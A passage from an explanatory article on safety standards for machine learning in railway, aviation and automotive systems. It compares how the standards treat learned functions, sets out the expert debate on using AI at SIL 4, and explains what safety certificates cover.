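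The amendment requires the training data to include enough examples to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that an unrepresented situation will occur in practice. For SIL 4, the railway would need to show that dangerous situations not represented in the obstacle detector's training data are extremely rare or that something else handles them. The amendment gives no method for measuring how rare such situations are.

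The amendment is more permissive about tools. The table of architecture techniques does not directly apply to tools that produce source code or application data, so a developer may use an AI system to draft code or tests if they follow the standard's existing rules for tools. Because cloud-based models change over time, the amendment advises developers to record the version they used and consider keeping a local copy. This is reasonable, since an assessor may need to reproduce the result years later.

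In aviation, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first issue concentrates on models that developers train before service and then leave unchanged. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built up its guidance in stages, which lets designers start with functions where a person can still catch errors. The second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025.

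These documents differ most in who chooses the target:

| Document | How it handles learned functions | Numerical safety target |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | One entry, on fault correction | PFD and PFH limits for the whole safety function |
| ISO 21448 | Developers search for hazardous scenarios | Developers set and justify their own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers derive AI requirements and argue that they have met them | Developers set and justify their own |
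| UL 4600 | Developers write a safety case | Developers set and justify their own |
| EN 50716 | Not recommended at any SIL | None for software |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A development process for models fixed before service | None for the model; separate aircraft rules limit catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |

None of the standards sets an acceptable error rate for a learned function on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Putzer proposed a measure called λ_AI, modelled on the hazard rate in functional safety, but did not define it precisely.

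### Should a SIL 4 function contain AI at all?

Engineers disagree about whether this standards work is heading in the right direction. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) investigated TR 5469 and concluded, as their title states, that there is *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. Peter Ladkin objected to the report before ISO and IEC published it. In his mailing-list post *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (Ladkin, 2022), he recalled having argued a year earlier that the report's drafters had misunderstood the problem.

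He cited two results in support. A Cambridge group that included Ross Anderson had shown that changing only the order of the training data can produce networks that behave differently. A team at Google had found that most deep networks are underspecified, meaning that the training data and tests leave much of their behaviour undetermined. Both support Salay and colleagues' earlier observation about training and are a serious difficulty for any standard that relies on evidence about the development process.

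Ladkin also reported that senior people in AI thought it possible that deep learning "does not work". Networks have since proved more capable than this suggested, but the underspecification remains a safety problem.

Les Chambers, who has worked on safety-critical systems for 50 years, argues in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that the most effective way to assure performance at SIL 4, or at ASIL D, the highest level in the car standard, is to remove the AI "black box". He considers attempts to write functional safety standards for AI-driven vehicles fruitless, because nobody fully understands how these systems work and they have proved unreliable. He still expects trustworthy networks eventually, and he thinks Waymo is moving towards them with expensive, sensor-laden cars that stay within mapped areas.

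His argument is strong for camera-based perception but weaker for a small network when engineers can prove bounds on its every output, because such a network is no longer a black box for safety purposes. Removing the AI also means losing a capability when no conventional function can do the same job, as with detecting an obstacle 500 m ahead of a train.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in the same mailing-list thread that an engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took that risk (Kindermann, 2025). In future, he wrote, an engineer might have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. He reported that some people think this change will never happen, while others think it already has, perhaps for applications with fewer inputs than a self-driving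 car.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a railway can install a learned detector without relying on it to reach a SIL. Suppose a train's driver and conventional signalling already meet the risk target, and engineers add a detector that warns the driver of obstacles. TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk. The engineers then take no credit for the detector in their calculation, as Chambers would want, and passengers still benefit when it detects a fallen tree before the driver does.

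This works only if the network doesn't weaken the existing protection. A driver who comes to rely on the warnings may watch the track less carefully, and meeting the risk target would then depend on the network. The option is not available on a driverless train, because there is no driver for the network to assist.

Kindermann also pointed out that some people would not want strict rules for AI that provides less risk reduction than SIL 1. He worries that developers may put data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, without managing requirements, controlling versions or showing that the concept is valid. These basic practices take little work compared with producing SIL 4 evidence, and they would improve even a network that nobody relies on for safety.

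### What a safety certificate covers

A certificate that mentions both AI and a high SIL may cover the learned function itself or only the software or hardware that supports it. The draft railway amendment separates the learned function from the model's program and training algorithm, which are conventional software engineering, and from the computer and platform software that run the trained network. Assessors can examine these other parts under existing rules without deciding whether the network recognises a fallen tree.

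Buyers therefore need to check what the assessor examined:

- A certificate for a processor covers hardware failures and the way its makers designed it. It sets a claim limit for functions that use the processor.
- A certificate for a development tool supports the use of that tool under stated conditions. It does not certify the networks that developers train with it.
- A certificate for a safety function has to cover everything from the sensor to the brakes, including the network's errors if the function depends on the network.

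Suppose an obstacle detector's computer has a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the SIL 4 range. If its network misses 4 per cent of obstacles and the train meets two a day, the network alone fails 3.3 × 10⁻³ times per hour, about 670,000 times as often as the computer. A SIL 4 certificate for the computer would be correct, but the complete function would not reach SIL 1.

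Chambers wrote in October 2025 that he had not yet found an AI-driven guidance system that could deliver SIL 4 or ASIL D performance. A vehicle that contains AI can still have a function certified at one of these levels if a conventional guard performs that function by itself. For the energy-saving train, the certificate would cover the guard's speed and position sensors, its braking calculation and the brakes, but not the network.
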